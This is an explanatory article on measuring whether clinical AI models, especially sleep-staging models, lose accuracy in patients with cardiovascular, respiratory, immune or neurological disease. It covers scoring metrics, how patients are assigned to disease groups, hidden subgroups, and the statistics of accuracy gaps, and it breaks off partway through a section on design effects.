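# Testing whether a clinical AI model keeps its accuracy in patients with cardiovascular, respiratory, immune or neurological disease

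## What is being tested, and how a sleep model is marked

Clinical AI models take a patient's signals, images or records and return a medical finding. Developers usually report a model's accuracy as a single average over everyone in the test. But many patients have a comorbidity, a disease besides the condition the model assesses, and the model may be less accurate for them than that average.

*What radio waves tell us about sleep!* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that recovers a sleeper's breathing from reflected radio waves and infers sleep stages from that breathing alone. A doctor might use such a model on a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways that can change how a person breathes.

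A test by disease group measures how often a clinical AI model is right in test patients who share a recorded diagnosis or category of diagnoses. The researcher calculates the model's accuracy in this disease group and in a comparison group, which is either everyone in the test set or only the patients without the disease. The accuracy gap is the comparison group's accuracy minus the disease group's accuracy, in percentage points.

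Average accuracy across all patients doesn't show whether a model is accurate in patients with a particular disease, because a small group barely changes the average. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test patients have COPD, and the model labels 60% of the night correctly in them and 82% in everyone else. The average is 80.9%, only 1.1 points lower than it would be without the COPD patients.

### The overnight recording and its labels

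Polysomnography (PSG) is the overnight laboratory recording that doctors use to assess sleep. Electrodes pick up brain waves (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), eye movements and chin muscle tone, while other sensors track heartbeat, airflow, breathing effort and blood oxygen. A trained expert divides the recording into about a thousand 30-second epochs and gives each one of five labels: wake, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, or one of the non-REM stages N1, N2 and N3, which run from drowsiness to deep sleep. The labels are plotted over time in a stepped chart called a hypnogram. Labeling one recording takes one to three hours.

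Experts follow the scoring manual of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), the US professional body for the field. *Staging by the Book* (Hardarson, Popov and colleagues, 2026) translates the manual into computer code, which shows the order of its checks. The first check is for deep sleep (N3), which requires slow waves, large swings at roughly 0.5 to 2 cycles per second, to fill at least a fifth of the epoch. If they don't, the epoch is wake if more than half of it shows alpha rhythm (8 to 12 cycles per second, typical of a relaxed person with closed eyes) or other signs of wakefulness such as blinking. REM sleep requires low, mixed-frequency brain waves, rapid eye movements and a slack chin muscle, with no sleep spindle (a short burst of faster waves) or K-complex (a single large wave that stands out from the background). A spindle or K-complex makes the epoch N2 if it falls in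 the first half of that epoch or the last half of the one before.

The manual defines N1 largely by the loss of the alpha rhythm, which is replaced by low, mixed-frequency waves. Some people produce no alpha rhythm even when awake, so for them the scorer looks for a slowing of the background rhythm, slow eye movements or a type of sharp wave. Many epochs contain no decisive sign of any stage, and the scorer then uses the neighbouring epochs. For example, after an epoch of REM sleep, the scorer continues to mark REM if the waves are low and the chin muscles are slack, provided there has been no spindle or arousal (a brief shift towards waking).

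Across 50 recordings, the code of Hardarson and colleagues, which applies these rules, matched the majority vote of ten experts in only 60.5% of epochs. A reviewer examined 20 epochs from the recording used for development, traced the disagreements mainly to waves that the software had missed or misidentified, and found the rules themselves mostly sound. This is thin evidence because it comes from a single night, but it suggests that much of the expert's skill lies in recognising the waves, and some diseases alter those waves.

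### What the model reads

Researchers mark the model against the expert's labels, called the reference labels, which they treat as correct. They do this whatever signal the model takes in, which varies a lot between models.

Some sleep models use the same brain waves as the expert. YASA, a free program, uses one brain-wave (EEG) channel, one eye channel and one chin-muscle channel. Other models use no brain signal. *Holter-to-Sleep* (2026) uses a single-lead electrocardiogram, a simple trace of the heartbeat, and *Sleep staging in the ICU with heart rate variability and breathing signals* combines heartbeat with breathing in intensive-care patients. Many wristbands use the pulse.

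Such models can work because sleep stages affect more than the brain, including how people breathe. *Respiratory rate variability in sleeping adults without obstructive sleep apnea* covers 38 people with an apnea-hypopnea index (AHI, the number of pauses or marked reductions in breathing per hour of sleep) below 5. Their breathing rate varied most in wake and REM sleep and became steadier from N1 to N3. But N1 and N2 are distinguished by brain waves that have no obvious counterpart in breathing, so developers of breathing-based models often merge the two stages into "light sleep".

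Merging sleep stages makes scoring easier for people as well as models. *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023) reports that when ten experts labelled the same 50 recordings, pairs of experts agreed on 79.1% of epochs with five stages and 83.7% with four. Four-stage and five-stage accuracies are therefore not comparable.

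The choice of signal also affects which diseases pose a risk. Lung disease may disturb the breathing signal that a model uses without making the expert's labels less reliable, because the labels come from brain waves. Neurological disease can make the labels doubtful even when breathing looks normal. If the model uses brain waves, neurological disease can affect both its input and the labels it is marked against.

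### Accuracy, F1 and kappa

Accuracy is the share of epochs in which the model's stage matches the reference label. Chen, Pruett and Scullin (2026), in *YASA automated sleep staging performance across seven nights of normal sleep*, recorded 75 healthy young adults for up to seven nights each and compared YASA's staging with an experienced technician's. Accuracy, calculated for each night and then averaged, was 82.9%. Pooling all 430,792 epochs in their results gives 83.2%. The difference is trivial here, but pooling gives long recordings more weight than short ones. Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues (2025), in *SLEEPYLAND*, a comparison of sleep-staging models across two dozen data sets, consider the score per recording more clinically appropriate.

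Accuracy changes little when a model misses a rare stage. The technician labelled 10,722 epochs, about 2.5%, as N1, and YASA got 4,442 of them right. If it had got none right, its accuracy would have dropped by only about one percentage point.

The F1 score avoids this by taking one stage at a time. It combines two shares:

- Recall is the share of the expert's N1 epochs that the model also labelled N1: 4,442 of 10,722, or 41%.
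- Precision is the share of the model's N1 epochs that the expert also labelled N1: 4,442 of 16,114, or 28%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is closer to the lower of the two. It is 0.33 for N1 and 0.85 for N2. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the five stages, so N1 counts as much as N2 although it is far rarer. On these nights macro-F1 is 0.74, about 0.09 below the accuracy.

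Cohen's kappa deals with lucky matches. N2 takes up nearly half of a typical night, so two scorers who handed out labels at random, but used N2 that often, would still coincide on many epochs. To find this chance agreement, take each stage, multiply the share of epochs that one scorer gave it by the share that the other gave it, and add up the five products. Then:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

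With observed agreement of 0.80 and chance agreement of 0.40, kappa is (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.67. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how the patient's night divides between the sleep stages. If the division is more even, chance agreement might be 0.30, and the same observed agreement of 0.80 gives a kappa of 0.71, so two groups of patients can have equal accuracy but different kappas.

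### How closely experts agree

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well human scorers agree with each other. *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 studies of adults and found a kappa of 0.76 between human scorers (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.81). In the study by Nikkonen and colleagues, ten experts from seven sleep centres scored healthy volunteers and people at risk of sleep apnea, insomnia or restless legs. Their kappa was 0.71, and all ten agreed on 48% of epochs. *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* (2013) found raw agreement of about 83% with the majority's choice among more than 2,500 scorers.

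| Stage | Kappa, Lee and colleagues | Kappa, Nikkonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wake | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| N1 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| N2 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| N3 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| REM | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| All stages | 0.76 | 0.71 |

In the column for Lee and colleagues, the overall kappa is higher than the kappa for any single stage. This cannot happen within one set of labels, because the overall kappa is a weighted average of the stage kappas, so the pooled values presumably come from different subsets of the 11 studies. The ranking of the stages is more reliable than the exact values. N1 scores lowest in both columns, as it did for YASA.

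Agreement between scorers depends a good deal on local habit. Among the ten experts, pairs from the same centre had kappas of 0.78 to 0.85, while the lowest kappa for any pair was 0.58. *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* reports 0.93 for three raters, far above the other results. A team that agrees so closely is a poor standard for testing software that other people will mark.

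When a model is marked against the consensus of several experts, it can score higher than the experts' agreement with one another. On 25 healthy sleepers, the combined model of Dei Rossi and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 85.2% against the consensus, while the best of the five human scorers reached 80.8%. *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* treats agreement between experts as an upper bound on what software can achieve. That is roughly right when the labels come from one person, because no model can predict that person's mistakes.

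### Healthy and mixed training populations

The meaning of a score in a disease group depends on who was in the training data. In *AI Generalisation Gap In Comorbid Sleep Disorder Staging*, Bose, Maiti and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-wave model on typical sleepers from the Sleep Heart Health Study, a large US cohort. The model classified 87.8% of epochs correctly in typical sleepers and 55.1% in 100 stroke patients at a hospital in Bangalore. Macro-F1 fell from 81.9% to 51.9%.

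When the researchers trained the same design on stroke patients instead, accuracy in other patients from that group was 74.7%. Training on patients therefore recovered about 20 of the 33 lost points. Those 20 points may not all come from learning the effects of stroke, because the patients also shared a hospital and the model will have adapted to its equipment and scoring habits too.

If a model was trained on healthy people, a disease-group test measures transfer, meaning whether patterns learned from healthy sleep still hold in sleepers unlike any in the training data. A large accuracy gap is unsurprising in this case, so a small one would be impressive. If the training population was mixed, such as the clinic patients and community volunteers behind the radio-wave model, people with the disease may already be in the training data. The test then measures whether the model learned their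 patterns as well as it learned the majority's. Passing is evidence that the model works for the disease as it occurs in that population, but weaker evidence that it would work in a hospital whose patients are much sicker.

A large training set is not necessarily a mixed one. One model that Dei Rossi and colleagues tested was trained only on the Sleep Heart Health Study, which holds more than 8,000 recordings, and it failed on other data sets. Even a mixed training set leaves some groups out. In *Fully-automated sleep staging*, Strøm, Skjærbæk and colleagues (2026) began with a model trained on recordings from 12 sites, including children, healthy adults and people with sleep apnea, but no cohort with neurodegenerative disease. Its kappa was 0.82 on new recordings from those sites, but 0.66 on recordings from Danish and German research centres that study Parkinson's disease and REM sleep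 behaviour disorder, a condition in which people act out their dreams and which often precedes Parkinson's.

Disease cannot fully explain that drop. The research recordings included 89 people with neither condition, and the model's kappa did not differ significantly between them and the patients. Differences in age, equipment and scoring practice probably explain much of the drop.

### Three ways disease can lower the score

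Input shift is a change in the signal or image the model receives, caused by the disease, its treatment or the recording equipment. *Breathing variability*, for instance, lists both disease and sleep among the influences on how much breathing varies. Reference-label shift is a change in how reliably experts assign the labels or in the rules they use. In Parkinson's disease, for example, Strøm and colleagues cite a kappa of about 0.61 for agreement between experts. Stage-mix shift is a change in how much of the night the patient spends in each sleep stage or how often the patient switches between stages.

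A different mix of sleep stages can lower accuracy even in healthy people. In the study by Chen and colleagues, healthy volunteers spent three of their nights with only five and a half hours in bed. The people, equipment and scoring rules stayed the same, but median agreement between YASA and the technician fell from 84.6% on normal nights to 82.5% on the short nights, and in REM sleep from 84.1% to 76.3%. Illness can also change how people move between stages. Bose and colleagues found that the probability of a transition from N2 straight to waking was 0.35 in stroke patients, against 0.16 in healthy sleepers. Frequent transitions make scoring harder for humans too. In the study by Nikkonen and colleagues, ten experts agreed less on recordings in which the stages changed more often.

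## Sorting patients into disease groups

To measure any of these effects, a researcher must first decide which test patients have the disease. They can ask the patients, look up the diagnosis codes that hospitals and doctors file for billing and statistics, infer the disease from medication lists, or have someone read the patients' full charts or examine them. The group of patients counted as having the disease often differs from one method to another.

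### Finding out who has the disease

*Data enhancement for co-morbidity measurement among patients referred for sleep diagnostic testing* (Ronksley, Tsai and colleagues, 2009) compared questionnaires with diagnosis codes in 2,149 adults sent for sleep testing in Calgary, Canada. The patients answered questions about nine diseases, and the researchers searched the previous two years of hospital and billing records for matching codes. The table gives the share of patients with each of six of these diseases. Kappa measures agreement between the two sources.

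| Disease | Patient's report | Codes | Both | Either | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 13.4% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 14.6% | 0.79 |
| Asthma | 16.7% | 11.5% | 7.8% | 20.3% | 0.49 |
| COPD | 3.1% | 3.6% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 0.31 |
| Heart failure | 3.4% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 0.28 |
| Stroke | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.22 |
| Cardiac arrhythmia | 5.7% | 30.4% | 4.0% | 32.2% | 0.14 |

The two sources list similar numbers of COPD patients, 67 and 77, but only 24 patients appear in both. A researcher can test the model on 120 COPD patients by accepting either source, or on just those 24 by requiring both.

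Some of the disagreement comes from the rules for reading the codes. The stroke rule required a hospital stay in the past two years with stroke as the main diagnosis, so it missed people with lasting damage from an older stroke. For arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm), one code was enough, and the list included unspecified fast or slow heartbeats, so the rule may have included people with minor complaints. Ronksley and colleagues attributed the arrhythmia mismatch to the questionnaire instead, since many patients don't know the term or their diagnosis.

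Patients leave even serious diseases off questionnaires. *(Dis)concordance of comorbidity data and cancer status* compares charts with questionnaires for 121 people, all with cancer in their charts, and reports that only 31 of them ticked cancer.

Diagnosis codes are usually correct, but they are often missing for patients who have the disease. *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time* (Januel, Luthi and colleagues, 2011) compared the codes of 3,499 Swiss hospital patients with their charts, which nurses read at about 45 minutes per patient. In 2003, 83% of the patients coded with heart failure had it according to their charts, but only 26% of the patients with heart failure in their charts had the code. One likely reason is that two of the three hospitals could store only ten diagnoses per stay.

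*The predictive value of ICD-10 diagnostic coding* (Thygesen, Christiansen and colleagues, 2011) confirmed 98% of the codes it checked in a Danish registry. It checked only first-listed diagnoses, so the figure may not apply to comorbidities, which are usually listed later.

Questionnaires and codes both miss disease that no doctor has diagnosed. *Methods for identifying 30 chronic conditions* (Tonelli, Wiebe and colleagues, 2015) applied a set of coding rules to 574,409 adults in Edmonton, Canada. The prevalence of chronic kidney disease was 3.6% using codes alone, but 20.8% when people whose blood or urine tests met the criteria were also counted. When a model is tested by disease group, people with unrecorded disease end up in the comparison group.

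Medication lists can reveal a disease that a doctor treated but didn't code. But many drugs have several uses. Beta-blockers, for example, treat high blood pressure, arrhythmia and migraine. *Protocol for the development of the Wales Multimorbidity e-Cohort (WMC)* therefore combines sources, identifying common mental disorders from 89 diagnosis codes, 15 symptom codes and 601 treatment codes. Drug records can also be incomplete. The Edmonton data covered medication only for people aged 65 or over.

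Even a correct diagnosis code may not show how severe a disease is. The label COPD covers both a smoker with a mild cough and a patient who needs oxygen at home, and a sleep model that uses breathing signals might be accurate for only one of them. How long a patient counts as having a disease depends on the classification rule. Tonelli and colleagues treat asthma as permanent from the first code, so a person without symptoms for ten years still counts, but they stop counting depression after two years without a new code. A diagnosis code alone also doesn't show whether treatment has brought the disease under control.

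### From diagnoses to groups

Many single diagnoses are too rare to test separately, so researchers merge them, often using standard lists such as the Charlson and Elixhauser comorbidities. According to *Risk adjustment performance of Charlson and Elixhauser comorbidities*, Charlson weighted 17 conditions by how well they predicted death, and Elixhauser identified 30 associated with it. The current version of *Elixhauser Comorbidity Software Refined for ICD-10-CM*, from the US federal-state health data partnership HCUP, has 38 categories. These lists are useful for comparing death rates between hospitals, but their categories were not chosen for their effect on brain waves, breathing or X-rays.

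The same category name can also cover different patients in different code lists. *Developing Country-Specific Charlson Comorbidity Index Mappings for Use With German Administrative Data* counts one code for swollen veins in the gullet as moderate to severe liver disease only if the patient also has a liver diagnosis. The standard list from 2005 counts that code even without a liver diagnosis.

The alternative is to group patients by organ system. The radio-wave study by He and colleagues does this, with cardiovascular, respiratory, immune and neurological groups. But many diseases belong to more than one system. In multiple sclerosis, the immune system attacks the insulation around nerve fibres, so the disease is both immune and neurological. The ICD, the international list of disease codes, puts it under the nervous system.

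Immune diseases are spread across several diagnosis chapters. HCUP's *User Guide* (2019) lists a chapter that combines blood diseases with "certain disorders involving the immune mechanism", but rheumatoid arthritis is in the chapter on joints and muscles, psoriasis is in the one on skin, and Crohn's disease is in the one on digestion. A researcher who took the immune group from that one chapter would miss all three. Researchers need to record which diseases belong to each group before anyone sees the model's results, because moving a few multiple sclerosis patients from one small group to another can change the accuracy gap measured for each group.

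A broad category can hide a model's failure in one condition. Suppose a neurological group has 200 patients, of whom 180 have migraine and 20 have Parkinson's disease. If the model is as accurate for the migraine patients as for patients outside the group, but 20 percentage points less accurate for those with Parkinson's, its accuracy for the whole group is only 2 points lower than for patients outside it. HCUP's *Elixhauser Comorbidity Software Refined for ICD-10-CM User Guide, v2021.1* now separates dementia, epilepsy and disorders affecting movement, but still has a category for other neurological disorders. Januel and colleagues left that category out of their chart review because they found its definition too broad and vague.

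Overlap causes the opposite problem, an accuracy gap for a disease that doesn't itself lower the model's accuracy. About a quarter of the Edmonton adults had at least two of the 30 conditions. Suppose COPD lowers a model's accuracy by 6 points and heart failure doesn't lower it at all, but half the heart-failure patients also have COPD. The model will then be 3 points less accurate for the heart-failure group than for people with neither disease. Testing only heart-failure patients without COPD would remove this gap, but it would exclude half the group. The remaining patients would also be less typical, because heart failure often comes with other diseases.

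### How wrong diagnoses shrink the gap

Wrong diagnoses put some patients in the wrong group, and the effect is easy to calculate. Let A be the model's accuracy in people without the disease and A − g its accuracy in people with it, so g is the true accuracy gap. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients coded as having the disease who do have it. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of uncoded patients who don't have it.

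Now assume that coding errors are unrelated to the model's accuracy. The wrongly coded patients then score A on average, like everyone else without the disease, and the missed patients score A − g. So:

accuracy in coded patients = PPV × (A − g) + (1 − PPV) × A = A − PPV × g

accuracy in uncoded patients = NPV × A + (1 − NPV) × (A − g) = A − (1 − NPV) × g

Subtracting the coded patients' accuracy from the uncoded patients' gives:

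observed gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × g

With a PPV of 0.8, an NPV of 0.9 and a true gap of 5 points, the observed gap is (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) × 5, or 3.5 points. These values are realistic. In the Swiss data for 2003, codes had a PPV of 0.83 and identified about a quarter of the 17.9% of patients whose charts showed heart failure, which gives an NPV of about 0.86. A true gap of 5 points would again appear as about 3.5.

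The equations in *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* show that both predictive values depend on how common the disease is. When the disease is rare, false positives cause most of the error. Suppose 2% of patients have the disease, and a questionnaire detects 80% of them and correctly clears 95% of everyone else. Only about a quarter of the people it flags have the disease, and a true accuracy gap of 5 points between patients with and without the disease shrinks to 1.2 points.

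*Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* reports that classification errors unrelated to the outcome make real effects harder to detect but aren't expected to produce more false findings. Careless disease coding therefore makes a disease-group test easier to pass, because a real drop in accuracy is more likely to be missed.

However, the assumption behind the formula often fails. Hospitals are probably more likely to code heart failure when it is severe. Suppose the model loses 8 points in correctly coded patients but only 2 in the milder cases that the codes miss. With the same PPV and NPV, the observed gap is 0.8 × 8 − 0.1 × 2, or 6.2 points. If a tenth of all patients have the code, the average loss among everyone with the disease is only 4.8 points, so the observed gap is too large. False positives can also matter,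 because a breathless patient wrongly coded with COPD may have unusual breathing for another reason, and the model may do badly in that patient as well.

### Who gets into the test

The people in a test set are rarely typical of everyone with the disease. In Calgary, doctors had referred all the patients for suspected sleep problems, and about 80% had at least mild sleep apnea. Most patients in a comparison group without COPD would therefore have apnea. If apnea lowers the model's accuracy, it would lower the comparison group's results and make the gap for COPD look smaller than it would against healthy sleepers. Only 367 of the 2,149 patients had full polysomnography, which a test of sleep staging would normally need.

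Studies that recruit volunteers have a different bias. People with severe heart failure are less likely than people with mild heart failure to sign up for a night in a research laboratory, so volunteers with a diagnosis tend to be healthier than other patients with the same diagnosis.

Researchers also discard poor recordings, which illness can cause. For example, restless patients dislodge sensors. Suppose a model is 82% accurate in 80 of 100 COPD patients and 50% accurate in the other 20, whose recordings are noisy. Its accuracy in the whole group is 75.6%, but if the researchers drop the noisy recordings, it rises to 82%, which hides the model's poor accuracy in those 20 patients. Dropping them is reasonable if the model would also leave such recordings unscored in practice, provided the researchers report how many they discarded in each disease group.

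### Weak groups without a diagnosis code

Models sometimes fail in patients who share a feature that nobody recorded. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) give the classic example in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined a model trained to find 14 conditions in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. One condition was pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can collapse it.

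A radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had a drain, and 80% did. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

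The model had apparently learned to recognise the treatment. It performed worst in untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. Sorting patients by diagnosis would not have revealed this, because treated and untreated patients had the same diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification.

It also occurs without a misleading clue like the drain. A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The researchers in that case used a different method, in which an expert lists the possible subtypes in advance and labels them all. This method misses any subtype the expert doesn't foresee, whereas a review of mistakes depends on someone spotting the pattern and can easily miss a rare one.

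They also tried sorting the images automatically into clusters, using the model's internal features. For pneumothorax, chest drains were present in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method barely separated the known subtypes.

This problem persists. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always align with the attributes developers have recorded.

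### Searching the medical record for weak groups

When the record holds many attributes, software can search their combinations. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, describe a method called AFISP, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. They tried it on a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or unexpectedly need intensive care. The test data were 60,998 hospital stays, each described by 91 features, including more than 80 comorbidities. AFISP works as follows:

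1. It estimates the model's expected error for each patient from the 91 features.
2. It takes the worst 5% of patients by this estimate, then the worst 10% and so on, and calculates the model's AUC in each subset. The AUC was 0.986 for everyone and 0.919 for the worst 5%.
3. The user sets a minimum acceptable AUC. Subbaswamy and colleagues used 0.944, the score of a simpler model, and the worst 10% fell below it.
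4. A second program looks for short rules, with at most three features each, that distinguish this worst subset from the other patients.
5. AFISP keeps a rule only if the AUC among all patients who fit it is significantly below the minimum, after a correction for the number of rules tested, and the difference in error is large enough to matter.

Thirteen groups remained. The model performed worst in patients with both anaemia and an unspecified lung disease, with an AUC of 0.81 in 562 patients. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by a combination of features, so testing one diagnosis at a time would have missed those exact groups. But the groups overlap heavily, and eight involve lung disease or acute respiratory failure, so they represent only a few distinct problems.

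AUC depends on how different the patients are from each other, so a low AUC in such a group doesn't necessarily mean that the model assesses these patients poorly. In a mixed hospital population, the AUC is raised by easy comparisons, such as ranking a patient with sepsis above someone recovering from a minor operation. Among sepsis patients those comparisons are gone, so the AUC would probably fall even for a good model. Still, some of the loss was avoidable, since retraining the model with more patients from the group where it performed worst improved its AUC in that group.

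A group can also appear weak by chance. Slice Finder, an older program, tested all 34,716 combinations of up to two features in the same data and flagged 748 of them. If the model had no weak groups, running that many tests at the usual 5% significance level, without correcting for their number, would produce about 1,700 false alarms.

AFISP runs far fewer tests, but it used the same hospital stays to select its groups and to measure performance in them, and its correction doesn't fully account for the earlier search. Chance is unlikely to explain the results in the worst groups, given hundreds of patients per group and an AUC of 0.81 against a minimum of 0.944. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the smallest shortfall, where the AUC was 0.93. Subbaswamy and colleagues had no data from outside the hospital network to check the groups.

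AFISP can miss groups too. In 50 simulated trials with one planted group on which the model performed poorly, AFISP found the group about 83% of the time and Slice Finder found it about 95% of the time. Neither method can detect poor performance in patients who are absent from the test data.

### Searching the images themselves

If the record lacks the relevant feature, the search has to start from the images. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) uses a separate, general-purpose image model to turn each image into a list of numbers, then sorts the images into 15 clusters by these numbers and the predictions of the model under test. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that a model's own internal features are a poor basis for clustering because training makes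 a network ignore irrelevant variation, which may include the variation that causes its errors.

A model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays was about 90% accurate in most clusters of patients, but less than 60% accurate in some. Splitting the patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex revealed no group with accuracy that low. The clusters didn't match age, sex or ethnicity well, so a doctor who knew about a low-accuracy cluster would have no simple way to tell whether the next patient belonged to it.

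In skin lesions, the method found a cluster with an accuracy of 5%, containing 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones. The model must have classified at least 680 of the benign lesions as malignant. Because the clustering uses the model's predictions, it can produce a cluster made up largely of lesions classified as malignant, which will have very low accuracy whenever malignancy is rare. This cluster may just be a group of false positives, which is useful to inspect but isn't evidence of a distinct kind of patient. The accuracy gap between the best and worst of 15 clusters will also tend to be wider by chance than the gap between two sexes.

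Models that do well at the hospitals where they were trained usually do well at a new hospital too, so a buyer might reasonably pick the one with the highest average accuracy. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this pattern holds for all patients. They trained 1,800 models on four chest X-ray collections and recorded which images each model got right in a fifth. Their method, OODSelect, then used optimisation to search for a subset of those images on which models with higher accuracy on the original collections had lower accuracy.

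Across the whole fifth collection, the correlation between a model's accuracy on the old and new images was 0.86. In a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the collection, it was −0.60. The reversal also appeared in models that weren't used to choose the subset, so it is unlikely to be specific to particular models. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero in the images most often misclassified, so the subset isn't just a set of difficult cases.

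Reference-label shift could explain part of the reversal. If the new hospital labels some findings by different rules, a model that has learned the old rules better will disagree with the new labels more often. The recorded diagnoses only partly describe the subset. One category of disease in the lining of the lungs was recorded in 68% of the subset, compared with 61% of the whole collection. OODSelect needs hundreds or thousands of models and the reference label for every image, so a hospital can't use it to predict whether a model it has bought will be wrong about the next patient.

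## Comparing accuracy between groups

Once a researcher has sorted the test patients into groups, they can calculate the accuracy gap by subtracting one group's accuracy from the other's. The gap is harder to interpret because it depends on who is in the comparison group, how many patients the test includes, which differences between the groups the researcher adjusts for, and which score they use.

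### Choosing the comparison group

Comparing a disease group with everyone in the test set gives a smaller gap than comparing it only with the patients who don't have the disease, because the disease group's own patients are part of the average. As before, let A be the model's accuracy in patients without the disease and g the gap between them and patients with it. If p is the share of test patients who have the disease, then:

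accuracy in everyone = (1 − p) × A + p × (A − g) = A − p × g

gap against everyone = (A − p × g) − (A − g) = (1 − p) × g

Suppose 60% of the test patients have cardiovascular disease, and the model is 79% accurate in them and 84% accurate in the rest. Its overall accuracy is 81%, so the gap is 2 points when patients with the disease are compared with all patients, and 5 points when they are compared with patients without it. If only 5% of patients had the disease, the two gaps would be 4.75 and 5 points, and the choice of comparison would hardly matter. Comparing with all patients therefore understates the gap most for the most common diseases. A developer's promise that no group would fall more than 3 points below the overall average would allow a gap of up to 7.5 points between patients with and without a disease that 60% of them have.

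A reader who knows p can undo the shrinkage by dividing the published gap by 1 − p. The usual significance test for two groups assumes that nobody is in both, which is false when the comparison group is everyone. With 600 patients in the disease group, 400 others and a standard deviation of 8 points, that test would give the gap a standard error of 0.41 points instead of the correct 0.21. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) avoids both problems by comparing each subgroup with all the patients outside it.

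Those patients may still be ill, since they can have any disease except the one in question. A researcher could instead compare with people who have no recorded disease at all. The gap in accuracy will usually be larger, and it measures how much worse the model does in these patients than in healthy people. A hospital may have few such people.

### What a small group can show

A model's accuracy varies from one patient to the next, so a small group can have a low average by bad luck. Across the data sets on which Dei Rossi and colleagues tested their combined model, the standard deviation of macro-F1 between recordings ran from 4.3 to 11.2 points. Take 8 points as a middling value for accuracy too. The standard error of the gap is:

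standard error = SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of patients with and without the disease. With 35 and 640 patients it is 8 × √(1/35 + 1/640), or 1.39 points. If the observed gap is 2 points, the 95% confidence interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 1.39, which runs from about −0.7 to 4.7. The model could be slightly better in the disease group or nearly 5 points worse.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 35 patients. If the researcher recruited a million more people without the disease, the standard error would fall only to 1.35.

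Because the interval includes zero, the result would usually be reported as "no significant difference". This doesn't show that the model works equally well in both groups, though readers tend to take it that way. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an auditing procedure for clinical risk models and tries it on simulated data, points out that a result can be non-significant either because there is no disparity or because the smallest group is too small to reveal it.

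The number of patients needed to detect a gap follows from the same quantities. For two groups of equal size:

patients per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of a significant result if the gap is real. Detecting a gap of 2 points takes 2 × 7.84 × 64 / 4, or about 250 patients per group. Halving the gap quadruples the number of patients needed. With 640 patients in the comparison group, the disease group could be smaller but would still need about 156.

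With 35 patients, the chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points is only about 30%. At this sample size, the observed gap must exceed 2.7 points to be significant, so whenever a test detects a true gap of 2 points, the observed gap is larger than the true one.

### Testing whether the gap is small enough

To claim that a model keeps its accuracy in a disease group, a developer has to show that any loss of accuracy is acceptably small. In a non-inferiority test, the developer sets the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, in advance and claims success only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss lies below it. An equivalence test also requires showing that the model isn't better in the disease group by more than the margin. It usually uses a 90% interval, which is equivalent to a one-sided 5% test in each direction. Non-inferiority is normally the relevant test for a disease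 group because higher accuracy there isn't a problem.

With a margin of 3 points, the model fails the test in the 35 patients because their interval reaches 4.7. The model may still be as accurate in them, but the developer hasn't shown that it is. With 250 patients per group and an observed gap of 1 point, the interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4, so the model passes. With 5,000 per group and the same observed gap, the interval is about 0.7 to 1.3. The difference is now statistically significant, but the model still passes because the gap is smaller than the developer had agreed to tolerate.

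The result can depend on the margin. The comparison with 35 patients would have passed with a margin of 5 points. The developer should therefore set the margin before seeing any results, and base it on how large a loss of accuracy would change a patient's care. Strict margins require many patients. Showing that a gap is below 2 points takes about 250 patients per group if the true gap is zero, but about 1,000 if the true gap is 1 point.

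### Why a thousand epochs are not a thousand patients

The model's classifications of epochs from the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. If one person has unusual brain waves, the model may fail all night. So 35 patients with about a thousand epochs each provide less information about accuracy than 35,000 independent epochs would.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

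design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

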